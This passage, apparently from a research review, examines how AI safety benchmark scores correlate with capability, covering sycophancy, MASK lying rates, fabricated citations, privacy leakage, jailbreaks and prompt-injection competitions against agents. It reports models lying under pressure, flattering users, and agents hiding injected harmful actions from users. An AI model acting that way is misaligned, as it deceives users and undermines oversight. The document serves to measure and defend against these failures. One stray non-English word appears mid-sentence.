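TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as whether cracking your knuckles is bad for you. A model that has learned more facts is more likely to know the true answer, so the high correlation with capability is expected. Base models show a correlation of 69.7%, so chat training can't be the only cause. ETHICS also rewards knowledge, because a model has to understand a short description of someone's conduct and know how people would usually judge it, but doesn't have to behave well itself.

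On the sycophancy test, a stronger model may be better at working out what the user wants to hear. Chat training could also encourage sycophancy, because people tend to reward answers they agree with. But it is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlation, which is almost the same in base models (−65.6%).

The sycophancy score's correlation with capability, −66.8%, is strong for the purpose of comparing groups of models. It is about as large as the average correlation between two capability tests, with the opposite sign. Ren and colleagues sometimes describe it as "low" because training a bigger model would not raise the score. A researcher who ignored the correlation would credit the weaker group with resisting flattery when it may only have been less able to flatter.

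The evidence on bias is weaker. The intervals for CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval include both zero and correlations above 60%, so scores on these tests may be unrelated to capability or fairly closely tied to it.

### Opposite results within one bias test

Each BBQ question comes in two versions. For example, a passage might describe an older and a younger job applicant, followed by a question about which of them struggled with the software. In the ambiguous version, the passage doesn't include the answer, so the right response is that there isn't enough information. A model that names the older applicant has relied on a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds a sentence identifying who struggled, so the model only has to read carefully.

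Scores on the disambiguated half rise with capability, as they would on any reading test. Scores on the ambiguous half seem to fall slightly, perhaps because stronger models are more likely to draw conclusions that the passage doesn't support. The interval for this decline just reaches zero, so there may be no decline, but there is no evidence that scores on the two halves change with capability in the same way.

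Averaging the halves hides this. If capability is the only thing that links them, the average of the two standardised scores has a correlation with capability of about:

(0.768 − 0.373) / √(2 + 2 × 0.768 × (−0.373)) = 0.33

That is below the 40% cutoff, so the combined score would count as largely separate from capability even though one half of it is closely tied to capability. The combined score could also show a small gap between open-weight and proprietary models because a proprietary lead on reading offsets an open-weight lead on ambiguous questions.

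The BBQ paper presents the disambiguated half as a comparison for the ambiguous half, not as a measure of bias. According to Ren and colleagues, prominent developers, including Google DeepMind, have still reported it as a safety metric. Winogender, another bias test, correlates with capability at a similarly high 75.6%.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethics tests show this pattern because more capable models know more but don't necessarily behave better. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave.

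The researchers offer this only as a potential distinction. They warn that a test of behaviour may still measure capability, and that nobody should rely on such distinctions without calculating how the test's scores correlate with capability. Much of their paper argues that plausible verbal arguments have poorly predicted which safety tests follow capability, and they treat their own verbal arguments with the same caution.

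One recent comparison of stated norms with behaviour is inconclusive. *IDP-Bench* (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire about privacy norms and compared their answers with how they handled other people's information. The rank correlation was 0.67 when one model judged the behaviour and 0.47 when another did, and neither was statistically significant. Five of the eight models scored at least 6.6 out of 7 on the questionnaire, and with so little variation a correlation is hard to detect.

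If the distinction holds, a weaker group of models should trail on raw scores that depend on knowledge, but need not trail on those that depend on propensities. It should lead where scores correlate negatively with capability. TrustLLM's results mostly fit this prediction. Its largest proprietary lead, 38 points, was on TruthfulQA, while an open-weight model agreed with the fewest stereotyped statements. Newer data on fabricated references, lying, sycophancy and privacy allow further checks.

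### Fabricated references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and checked all 69,557 references they produced against three databases. He counted a reference as real if its title, authors and year matched a record closely enough. Producing real references from memory takes knowledge, so the less capable group should fabricate more references.

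The five open-weight models fabricated 41.3% of their references and the five proprietary models 42.3%. Naser concludes that whether a model's weights are public barely predicts its citation accuracy. He also notes that he balanced the groups by number but not by capability. The proprietary group includes GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which he ranks among the strongest models in the sample, and the open-weight group has no comparable model.

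On the face of it, this is evidence against the prediction, because the stronger group should have done better. But the near-tie depends partly on how one averages. The two GPT-5 models gave about 3,400 references each, while the others gave between 6,800 and 9,000, so the most accurate proprietary models count for least in the pooled figure. The cutoff for a real reference matters too. Well over half of the "fabricated" references were near matches, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references of this kind, it found 71 of them to be real. Recalculating from his published counts gives four versions of the comparison:

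| Fabrication rate | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Strict cutoff, all references pooled | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Strict cutoff, average of the five models | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Looser cutoff, all references pooled | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| Looser cutoff, average of the five models | 17.1% | 17.2% |

Proprietary models have a noticeable lead only in the second row, and that lead is small compared with the differences between models. Under the strict cutoff, rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both proprietary.

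Comparisons within model families give more support to capability as an explanation. Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 33.5% of its references, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout fabricated 49.4%. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano, which fabricated 23.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the main exception. It did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, which fabricated 48.8%. Fabrication also varied by field, from 26.6% in artificial intelligence to 50.1% in structural engineering, a difference Naser attributes to how much of each literature is in the training data. A model's willingness to hold back when unsure also affects the rate, as the section on calibration discusses. The audit gives no reason to think that open release makes models fabricate references, but with five models on each side and no matching on capability, it can't establish that the gap is zero after adjusting for capability.

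### Lying under pressure

Naser's audit measures knowledge together with willingness to guess. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from knowledge. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is intended to make someone else accept it. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is therefore inaccurate but not lying.

The test has 1,500 items, each about a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false statement would serve some other goal, such as defending an employer in a press statement. They then ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If these neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Another language model then works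 out which answer each response commits to. Two scores follow:

- Accuracy is how often the model's belief matches the truth.
- Honesty is the share of items on which the model does not lie. Evasive answers, and items on which the model has no consistent belief, don't count as lies.

The researchers checked 150 items by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them.

Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 87.3%) and lower on honesty (−59.9%). This is what we would expect if a model's knowledge is distinct from its propensity to lie. Both scores come from the same items, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the opposite correlations.

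The evidence that larger models lie more is weaker than the evidence that they aren't more honest. Small models often have no consistent belief about a fact, and the test can't detect a lie without one. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues left out the items on which a model had no consistent belief, the negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened. With those items left out, a stricter score that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts had no correlation with compute.

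The published results cover 8 proprietary and 24 open-weight models, enough for a rough comparison of the groups. In the averages below, "honest" means that the model stated its belief despite the pressure. In the remaining items, the model was evasive or had no belief.

| Models | Accuracy | Lied | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 proprietary | 75.5% | 44.2% | 25.0% |
| All 24 open-weight | 55.2% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
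| 7 proprietary with accuracy above 70% | 77.3% | 43.5% | 25.8% |
| 6 open-weight with accuracy above 70% | 74.3% | 41.4% | 24.5% |

The proprietary models lead by 20 points on accuracy and by one point on explicit honesty. Their lying rate is also 9.5 points higher, but that gap shrinks to about 2 points among models with accuracy above 70%. Most of the apparent honesty of open-weight models therefore comes from small models that lacked the knowledge needed to lie.

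Differences between developers are much larger than the remaining gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, though both are proprietary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also honest far more often than any other model, at 47.6%. Without it, the proprietary average for honesty would be 21.8%, below the open-weight average. The newest model in these results dates from February 2025, so the results can't show whether later honesty training has changed the pattern.

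### Sycophancy in newer models

Recent work on sycophancy contradicts the 2024 correlation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices, such as cleaning up after a pet, are good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, in which the user expressed the opposite preference without arguing for it, and counted a change of verdict as sycophancy.

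Models changed their verdict between 5% and 56% of the time, and the more capable ones did so less often. Jiang and colleagues measured capability by LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) scores, which were available for 12 of the models. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models were more sycophantic.

A difference between the two tests could explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues tell the model the user's preference outright, so even a weak model can follow it, and they include only topics on which the model already has a firm view. Developers may also have trained newer models to resist flattery. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear which explanation is right. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar reversal in TruthfulQA scores, which at first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, and rose only with later,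 still larger models. A capability correlation from one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

Jiang and colleagues also report a large raw gap. The two proprietary families, GPT and Gemini, changed their verdict 12% and 11% of the time, compared with 40% for Mistral, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma. But the open-weight models have only 2 to 27 billion parameters and belong to older generations such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, while the proprietary ones include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Size seems to account for a good part of the gap. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model changed its verdict 55.7% of the time and its 24-billion model 16.0%, which is within the proprietary range. The pattern is less clear for Gemma 2, whose 9-billion model changed its verdict only 8.1% of the time, less often than the 27-billion one.

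Rejecting a false mathematical statement takes mathematical skill as well as a tendency to disagree with the user. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked ten models to prove false statements and measured sycophancy as how often they produced a "proof". GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 29.0%. Sycophancy had a correlation of −0.62 with the models' problem-solving scores, though with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.90 to just above zero. The open-weight models all did worse than the proprietary ones, except OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which did about as well as the proprietary group. This suggests that the gap comes from the developer's training rather than the release of the weights. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-best problem-solving score but still a very high rate of sycophancy, so the differences should not be attributed to capability alone.

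Other results are mixed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that the more capable of six models resist pressure better. OpenAI's o3 gave way in 18.0% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13.0%, but GPT-4.1 accepted so many statements as true before any pressure that pressure could hardly make it more agreeable. A model can thus score low on sycophancy because it agrees with nearly everything from the start. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. Its largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive to these cues, but sensitivity varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

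### Privacy scores that rise and fall with capability

*Safetywashing* did not cover privacy, and two studies from 2026 find opposite relations with capability.

*POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models as personal assistants. Each assistant has a document about its user, a task, and a written policy on what it must not disclose, and it talks to another model that tries to draw out the protected details. The privacy score is the share of those details that stay hidden. Across 20 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.85 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.97) with scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. How much useful information the assistant shared had no clear relation to capability.

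*TRAP* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also gave models documents with private details, but tested them with two kinds of request. One requires the model to use a detail, for instance to enter a passport number in a booking tool. The other asks what the passport number is. A model should complete the task but refuse the question, since it can't tell who is asking. Here, models that completed more tasks usually kept fewer details private. Every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks revealed the detail at least 73% of the time. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 58.6% of tasks and kept 30.8% of the details private, while the 8-billion model completed 76.6% and kept only 9.4% private.

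The results probably differ because the two tests demand different things. In POLAR-Bench, a model protects privacy by understanding a written policy and applying it when someone tries to get round it, so the test measures comprehension as much as propensity. The main TRAP results come from a basic prompt without added privacy defences, and a capable model normally answers a plain question correctly. Some weaker models kept the detail private only because they couldn't read it. Moon and colleagues found that privacy scores were generally higher when the document was an image, and attribute this to reading errors.

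This also supports Ren and colleagues' warning about their distinction. Both tests measure what a model does rather than what it knows about privacy, yet one score rises with capability and the other falls. Capability may not be the cause of the pattern in POLAR-Bench either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning may simply have had better safety training, and they found that size alone was a poor predictor of the score. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, protected fewer details than the 8-billion version.

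Neither study shows a privacy disadvantage from open weights as such. On POLAR-Bench's overall score, which combines privacy with usefulness, the open-weight GLM-5.1 came first with 94.6 and the proprietary GPT-5.4 second with 92.6. In TRAP, the 13 open-weight models kept an average of 18.2% of details private, against 13.2% for the 9 proprietary models, but they also completed fewer tasks, 52.3% against 67.5%. Among models that completed more than 60% of the tasks, the six open-weight models kept an average of 12.4% of details private and the nine proprietary models 13.2%.

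## Robustness to altered text, jailbreaks and prompt injection

"Robustness" can mean three properties, whose scores relate to general capability in different ways. Perturbation robustness means still answering correctly when a question is reworded or contains typos. Jailbreak robustness means continuing to refuse harmful requests when a user tries to get round the refusal. Robustness to prompt injection means ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the model reads, such as an email. If a benchmark averages the three into one score, a proprietary model could lead solely because it handles typos better.

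### Altered text

Ren and colleagues tested their 26 open-weight chat models on three benchmarks of perturbation robustness. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool earlier leading models. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older set of reading tasks, and adds typos, word substitutions, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences. AdvGLUE++ uses stronger word changes. As a control, the researchers also calculated the capability correlation for the original GLUE questions. The intervals again come from Fisher's formula.

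| Test | Capability correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 62% to 91% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 36% to 83% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 9% to 72% |
| Original GLUE questions | 61.7% | 30% to 81% |

Scores on the original questions correlate with capability about as strongly as AdvGLUE scores do. The altered questions therefore seem to measure mostly how well a model reads, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the alterations don't meaningfully separate the tests from capability. AdvGLUE++ scores correlate less strongly with capability than scores on the original questions do, so its stronger alterations may measure something extra, but with 26 models the 16-point difference in correlation could easily be chance. A less capable group of open-weight models would score lower on all of these tests even if it had no particular difficulty with altered wording.

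A better measure is the drop from clean to altered accuracy, which is the difference between a model's scores on the same questions before and after the alteration. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Altered accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Drop | 10 points | 5 points |
| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | 75% | 75% |

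A scores 15 points higher than B on the altered text, which makes it look more robust. But A also lost twice as many points from its clean accuracy, so B looks more robust when the models are ranked by their drop. B had less accuracy to lose, though, since it started only 20 points above chance and A started 40 points above. The last row allows for this by dividing each model's altered accuracy above chance by its clean accuracy above chance. By that measure the models are equally robust, and A's lead on the altered text comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. None of these comparisons works for a model that was already guessing on the clean text, because it had no accuracy above chance to lose.

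The drop is also noisier than the two scores it comes from. If clean and altered scores are equally spread out, then:

reliability of the drop = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If the two scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the drop from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.5. A researcher therefore needs many questions per model before drawing conclusions from a low correlation between the drop and capability.

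Ren and colleagues point out that the researchers who first studied corrupted inputs proposed scores that controlled for capability, but later researchers returned to scores more closely tied to capability.

### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Ren and colleagues used HarmBench, a test with 410 kinds of harmful behaviour. The capability correlation was −31.4% for attack templates written by people, −42.8% for prompts written by another language model and −28.4% for text found by automated optimisation. More capable models therefore tended to give in more often, but the evidence is weak. Only the interval for the model-written prompts excludes zero, and only narrowly (−70% to −5%).

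The weaker models may have resisted only because they didn't understand the attacks. An attack succeeds when a model can follow the prompt and also agrees to it:

attack success rate = share of prompts the model can follow × share of those it agrees to

Suppose a weak model can follow 40% of the attack prompts and complies with half of those, so its attack success rate is 20%. A stronger model can follow 95% and complies with only 30% of those, so its rate is 28.5%. The stronger model gets the worse score even though it refuses a larger share of the attacks it can follow.

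Transferred attacks, which are developed against one model and then sent unchanged to others, make this problem worse. All three of Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests used them. An elaborate prompt that works on a large model may be too complex for a small one to follow, whereas an attacker targeting the small model would adjust the prompt until the model could follow it. One check is to give every model harmless tasks in the same elaborate format. If a model can't do those, its failure to do the harmful ones isn't evidence of safety.

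In older work, *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) also found that larger models tended to be easier to mislead. They put misleading examples in the prompts of open-weight models from five families, including Vicuna, Falcon and Llama 2, and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, from toxicity to privacy. Models trained to follow instructions also tended to be easier to mislead, while safety training made models harder to mislead. Developers usually give a chat model both kinds of training, so the relation between capability and vulnerability depends partly on how much of each a model has had.

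Newer models with more safety training may therefore show the opposite relation, and one large study found it. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to attack 29 target models, including proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable targets were harder to break, and a curve based on their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam test MMLU, accounted for 83% of the variation in attack success. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as consistent with the *Safetywashing* result, but the two findings conflict, because Ren and colleagues counted failed attacks rather than successful ones.

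The studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. Panfilov and colleagues' attacks adapted to each target, so weak models' confusion protected them less. Their targets were also newer, and the 83% figure excludes four early models, the three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B, which were much harder to break than their capability would predict. Llama 2 7B was also in Ren and colleagues' sample, where it had below-average capability. A few weak models with heavy safety training could make a correlation among 26 models negative.

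The most capable targets in this newer study were proprietary, so their resistance could come from their developers' safety training or product filters rather than capability. One result suggests that capability explains much of it. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to open-weight Qwen2.5 models alone, and it closely predicted how often attacks succeeded against proprietary reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. Taken at face value, this leaves little gap between equally capable open-weight and proprietary models. But the Qwen curve predicted better than the curves for other model families, so a researcher who had started from another family would have estimated a larger gap.

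The choice of attacker also affects the gap. Attack success fell fastest once a target was more capable than the strongest attacker, which scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. A proprietary model far above that level may look very safe partly because the researchers had only weaker models to attack it with.

### Prompt injection against agents

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a command line. An agent that follows a hidden instruction might send out a password or delete a file.

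Greater capability could make a model more or less vulnerable to prompt injection. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) explains that a model is vulnerable only if it is capable enough to follow the injected instruction. In the paper's experiments, which date from 2022, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) was about four times as vulnerable as the smallest (350 million), though vulnerability did not rise consistently with size among the models in between. But a more capable model may also be better at distinguishing its user's instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

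Four large evaluations from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to compare models' robustness with their capability. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk or shopping assistant. The participants didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation. Participants could attack an agent by talking to it, which worked in 5.7% of attempts, or by hiding instructions in its data, which worked in 27.1%. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models.

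*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a successor competition limited to hidden instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

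The other two evaluations each used a fixed set of attacks. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and tried 210 of the strongest on 34 models. They tested single steps of an agent's work and included both attacks by users and hidden instructions. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, had 19 models carry out 40 whole tasks on a command line, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in files and program output. They did 26,220 runs without defences.

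In the table, a negative correlation means that attacks succeed less often against more capable models.

| Evaluation | Capability measure | Relation between capability and attack success |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | GPQA | Negative but inconsistent; no coefficient in the main results |
| Bazinska and colleagues | An index of agent skills from the firm Artificial Analysis | Clearly negative, with exceptions; no coefficient in the main results |
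| Dziemian and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | −0.31 among 13 models (approximate 95% interval −0.74 to 0.29) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 (approximate 95% interval −0.68 to 0.25, taking the 16 models they plotted) |

All four results are in the same direction, but the two published coefficients are small and compatible with no relation. Even in Bazinska and colleagues' data, which show the clearest relation, the two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Dziemian and colleagues took most of their GPQA scores from Epoch AI but ran most models with extended reasoning switched off, so the two sets of scores may come from different configurations.

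Model size predicts even less. Bazinska and colleagues found no meaningful effect of size when they compared larger and smaller versions of the same model. Other comparisons within model families gave conflicting results. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. In INFUSE, by contrast, GPT-5 followed injected instructions in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested three Llama models without special defences and found that the most capable one was the most vulnerable on every benchmark. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that when models rank search results, vulnerability rises fairly steadily with size in the Gemma 3 family but irregularly in Qwen3.

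Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness to attacks more than its capability does. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The section on matched pairs also compares OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with proprietary models.

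#### Attacks that fail because the agent fails

As with jailbreaks, a weak agent can avoid an attack by accident. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) analysed 5,200 runs in which models read web pages containing real injections. Low attack success often meant that the model had failed before producing any usable output, not that it had resisted the attack.

The测量 method used to score attacks can change how strongly attack success correlates with ability. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues scored every run in two ways. A language model read the record of the run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent, and automatic checks looked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password. Ability can be measured on the same tasks by how often the agent passes the task's own tests without an attack. Across the 18 models with the necessary data, the correlation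 between ability and attack success is about 0.03 with the judge's scores and 0.53 with the automatic checks. By the second measure, more able agents tend to be more vulnerable, probably in part because carrying out an injected instruction also takes skill.

Compared with human reviewers, the judge tended to miss successful attacks. The automatic checks may flag some of an agent's ordinary work, since they flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.4% of runs, while the judge flagged it in only 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the 3.2% as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut many of the model's runs short.

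The drop from clean to altered accuracy works as a measure of robustness to typos, but it is misleading for prompt injection. GPT-5 completed 92.5% of its tasks without an attack and 94.3% with one, but under attack it often carried out the injected instructions alongside the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6%, but it followed the injected instructions in only 8.4% of runs. Judged by the drop in completed tasks, GPT-5 would look like the more robust of the two. A test of prompt injection has to report both how often the attack succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task.

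#### The gap between open-weight and proprietary agents

The published INFUSE scores show almost no gap between open-weight and proprietary models before controlling for capability. By the judge's scores, attacks succeeded in an average of 20.2% of runs for the seven open-weight models and 19.2% for the twelve proprietary ones. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs were cut short, raises the proprietary average to 20.7%. By the automatic checks, attacks succeeded less often against the open-weight models, at 13.1% compared with 16.8%. However, the open-weight models passed the tests on only 25% of tasks without an attack, compared with 43% for the proprietary ones, so they may have resisted some attacks only because they are less capable.

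Other evaluations favour proprietary models. Bazinska and colleagues found that the most secure systems were proprietary, though they caution that these may include safeguards outside the model. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still did better than GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues describe open-weight models as generally less robust, but the proprietary models in their competition varied widely. When they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 53% worked against the open-weight Qwen3 VL, 51% against Amazon's proprietary Nova 1 Premier, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

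The origin of the attacks can by itself create a gap between models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. A benchmark made mostly of attacks on open-weight models will therefore exaggerate the proprietary lead. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released to the public are an extreme case. All of them had worked on Qwen and failed on every proprietary model, a selection presumably made to avoid helping real attackers. That selection guarantees that a benchmark made only of those 95 attacks would show a huge gap.

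Reasoning settings and the software around a model also affect how often attacks succeed. Bazinska and colleagues found that switching on reasoning made most models more secure, except the very small ones. With reasoning on, 30% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Kimi K2, compared with 35% with it off. In the earlier competition, reasoning had no consistent benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the attack. The software that connects a model to its tools has a larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded, this time in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% succeeded again. If an open-weight model were tested in a bare research set-up and a proprietary model in a finished product, the gap between them would partly reflect this difference in software.

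### Which robustness scores need a capability control

Comparisons of open-weight and proprietary models' accuracy on altered text always need a control for capability. The simplest control is each model's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same questions. This is usually better than a general capability score because it measures the exact skill involved.

Jailbreak scores also need a control for capability, but researchers can't take its size or even its direction from an earlier study. They have to estimate the relation between capability and jailbreak scores in their own sample, then repeat the estimate leaving out one developer at a time. If the sign changes when the Llama 2 models are left out, the relation reflects Meta's safety training in 2023 more than capability. Researchers also should not count a model as robust if it can't follow the attack prompts.

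Controlling for general capability is likely to change the gap less for prompt injection. In INFUSE, attack success rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points and a correlation of −0.28 with capability, so a proprietary group one standard deviation more capable should have an attack success rate about 3 points lower for that reason alone. Given the interval around the correlation, the rate could be anywhere from 7 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Capability could therefore explain a gap of a few points, but probably not one of 20 points.

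Differences other than capability deserve at least as much attention. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on especially vulnerable tasks and cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% just by adding a warning about injected instructions to the prompt. Before adjusting a gap in injection robustness for capability, a researcher should check that both groups had the same instructions, tools, reasoning settings and attacks, and that the agents could do the task when not under attack.

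## Separating calibration from accuracy

A model that makes many mistakes can still be useful if its confidence shows people which answers to check. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration differs from honesty as MASK measures it, because a model can state what it believes and still be far too confident in it.

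In principle, a weak model can be as well calibrated as a strong one. But some scores that researchers use to measure calibration also depend heavily on accuracy, so they can make open-weight models look badly calibrated when they are just less accurate.

### The Brier score and calibration error

The Brier score counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome:

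Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a model is 80% confident in an answer, that answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it is wrong.

Root-mean-square calibration error, "calibration error" from here on, compares confidence with accuracy over groups of answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate:

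calibration error = √( sum over all bins of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in bin *k*, accₖ is the share of those that are right, and confₖ is the model's average confidence in them. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, applies this formula to 398 problems. On a test that small, even a perfectly calibrated model will show some error by chance. If a bin holds 40 answers, each given with 80% confidence, the typical error in that bin is √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 6 percentage points. Models should therefore answer the same number of questions before anyone compares their calibration errors.

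A little algebra shows how the two scores are related. Take all the answers in which a model has confidence *c*, and suppose that a share *p* of them are right. Each right answer adds (1 − *c*)² and each wrong one adds *c*², so the average is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p* − 2*pc* + *c*² = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging over every level of confidence gives:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

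The calibration term is (*p* − *c*)², and its square root is the calibration error. The refinement term is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the model is right half the time and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and its stated confidence is always 80%. Its calibration term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its Brier score is 0.10. Model B is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. Its calibration term is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its Brier score is 0.24. A has the better (lower) Brier score, although only B is perfectly calibrated. If A were proprietary and B open-weight, a researcher who used the Brier score to compare calibration would wrongly report that the proprietary model was better calibrated.

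### How closely each score followed accuracy in 2024

Ren and colleagues calculated both scores for their open-weight models on MMLU, the set of exam questions, and correlated each with accuracy on the same questions. A positive correlation means more accurate models got better scores. The intervals come from Fisher's formula.

| Score | Chat models (26) | Approximate 95% interval | Base models (27) | Approximate 95% interval |
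|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 90% to 98% | 98.6% | 97% to 99% |
| Calibration error | 20.1% | −20% to 55% | 2.5% | −36% to 40% |

Ranking these models by Brier score is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, with correlations with accuracy of 98.5% for the Brier score and 15.2% for calibration error. The results changed little on other question sets. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should use calibration error to compare models. They accept that the Brier score can work for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because its accuracy stays about the same.

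Calibration error follows accuracy much less closely than the Brier score does, as the intervals for their correlations with accuracy are far apart. However, the 20.1% correlation for calibration error does not establish that it is independent of accuracy, because the interval extends to 55%, well above the researchers' 40% cutoff for a low correlation.

Chat training made calibration worse, with calibration error on average 11.5% higher in the chat models than in the base models. A developer's choices after training the base model can therefore affect calibration, so comparing an open-weight base model with a proprietary chat model would give the open-weight one an unfair advantage.

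### Perfect calibration can be useless

Model B assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Any model could achieve the same calibration by always reporting its average accuracy, provided it had a correct estimate of that average.

Model C is also right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is 90% on half of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 30% on the other half, where it is right 30% of the time. C has the same accuracy and calibration error as B, but its users know which half of the answers to distrust.

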